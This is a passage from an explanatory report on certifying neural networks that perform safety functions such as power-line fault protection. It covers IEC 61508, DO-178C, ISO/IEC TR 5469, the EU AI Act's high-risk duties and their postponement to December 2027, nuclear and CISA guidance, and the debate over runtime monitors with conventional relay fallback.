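The study does not estimate how often the aircraft would leave a runway in service, which would require knowing how often each lighting condition, camera fault and piece of dirt occurs. The researchers chose which failures to model, and their experiments cover only the camera and the lighting. They list other failures that could matter, including a stuck front wheel, a blown tyre and a snow-covered runway. The network was trained and tested in the same simulator, so the simulated images may be easier for it than real ones. He and colleagues describe the number of runs as very low but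 do not give it, so the saving is hard to judge.

In one of the unsafe runs, the engine had run out of fuel and the aircraft stayed at the beginning of the runway, so the failure was unrelated to the network. A person looking at the plot could see this at once, but a program that collects failures for retraining would have included the run.

### What the safety standards require

A utility's assessor would probably start from IEC 61508 or one of its industry versions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was not written for neural networks. Its tables of software techniques list AI as a method for correcting faults during operation and advise against it from SIL 2 upwards. Detecting faults on a power line with a neural network is a different use, though people sometimes read the tables as a ban on AI in safety functions.

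The edition is more helpful on statistical evidence. Daniels and Tudor report that it recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating the software in a SIL 4 system. However, the annex that lists the required numbers of failure-free demands is only informative, so meeting those numbers does not by itself satisfy the standard. Under DO-178C, by contrast, developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate. DO-178C also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from measurements of the development process, because their results did not inspire confidence.

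An aviation assessor might therefore give little weight to a statistical claim that a process industry assessor would welcome. Neither would accept a search that found no failures as a substitute for the rest of the development process.

The technical report *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) is the main international document on AI and functional safety. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. The second needs additional methods to achieve the necessary properties, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function. The report gives advice but sets no requirements, which a related series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add.

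The company's network would perform a safety function, and whether additional methods are enough for it depends on the kind of fault. The relay and the trial provide a plausible safety case for short circuits, but the case for broken conductors depends entirely on how well the company can collect or stage realistic examples.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same new date.

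The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety do not qualify unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

A network that trips a breaker to disconnect a fallen conductor almost certainly qualifies. If the same network only sends warnings, the answer is less obvious. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lead to something like this:

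| Use of the network | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Trips the breaker itself | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage, as one of several precautions | Not high-risk |
| Analyses recordings to improve later operation | Not high-risk |

There is little difference between supporting a shutdown decision and warning the control room. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines require a system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes purely informative functions. Yet if operators come to depend on warnings, a missed one could still endanger people. The Commission says its examples are neither exhaustive nor final.

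For a high-risk system, the Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. "At most one missed fault in 1,000" would be such a threshold, but the Act sets no number for protective devices. A search tool's count of failures cannot show that the network meets the threshold, so the company would still need the trial. For critical infrastructure, the provider generally carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

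Nobody can approve a trip that has to happen within 40 milliseconds. The company could instead let engineers disable the network, review its decisions and set its limits, which seems a more sensible form of human oversight for such a fast device.

Companies also lack most of the technical standards they need. A provider that meets an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

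Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether the company's yearly retraining counts as a significant change. Retraining can alter every decision near the threshold while the design documents stay the same, so planning for compliance would be safer.

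### Nuclear regulators and industrial control

In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States jointly published non-binding principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators expect established nuclear safety principles to apply to AI as well, and suggest assessing each use by the consequences of a failure and the degree of autonomy. Both would be low for a network that forecasts maintenance and high for one that shuts down a reactor without human approval.

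For other plants, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to consider first whether they need AI for the task, to test it before use, to keep people responsible for decisions, and to make sure the plant can carry on safely if the AI fails. They are particularly doubtful about letting language models make safety decisions. The line-protection network is much smaller and more predictable than a language model, but the advice on fallback applies equally to it.

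### Whether networks belong in protective functions at all

Some engineers would keep neural networks out of protective functions. They have a strong case wherever a simple device can do the job, because engineers can inspect its logic completely. Supporting a weaker claim about a network takes tests on thousands of demands, a validated simulator and a qualified tool. Littlewood and Strigini's advice to design plants so that no software has to be extremely reliable also supports this view.

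Zheng and colleagues take a similar view of foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and many newer robots. They would let these models interpret a scene or propose plans, but not control a machine directly. However, they accept a learned controller if a monitor watches it and a verified controller can take over. In their scheme, testing finds the failure modes and helps set the monitor's thresholds.

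If the company leaves the network out, and one fault in 100 is a broken conductor that the relay cannot detect, the probability of failure on demand is at least 0.01, ten times the target. A network that catches 95% of these faults reduces their contribution to 0.0005. The company should prefer a simpler detector if one could do the same, but a rule against networks would still leave the relay unable to detect broken conductors.

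A reasonable compromise is to let either device open the breaker, so the network can add trips but never block one. The remaining harm is false trips, which can be serious if the line supplies a hospital or several lines trip at once. The company would therefore have to limit false trips separately and test what happens when one software error affects many lines on the same day.

In their December 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to spread through critical infrastructure anyway. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. As AI replaces human labour, they expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course.

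They recommend managing AI in infrastructure with established practices for reducing the risks of new technology, and starting now, before changes become too expensive or impractical. They address their proposals to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies in the United States, but consider them relevant elsewhere too. The point about timing is convincing for protective equipment. A company that keeps its relays in service can switch off a faulty neural network the same day. If it has removed them and no longer employs the engineers who knew how to set them, going back may take years.
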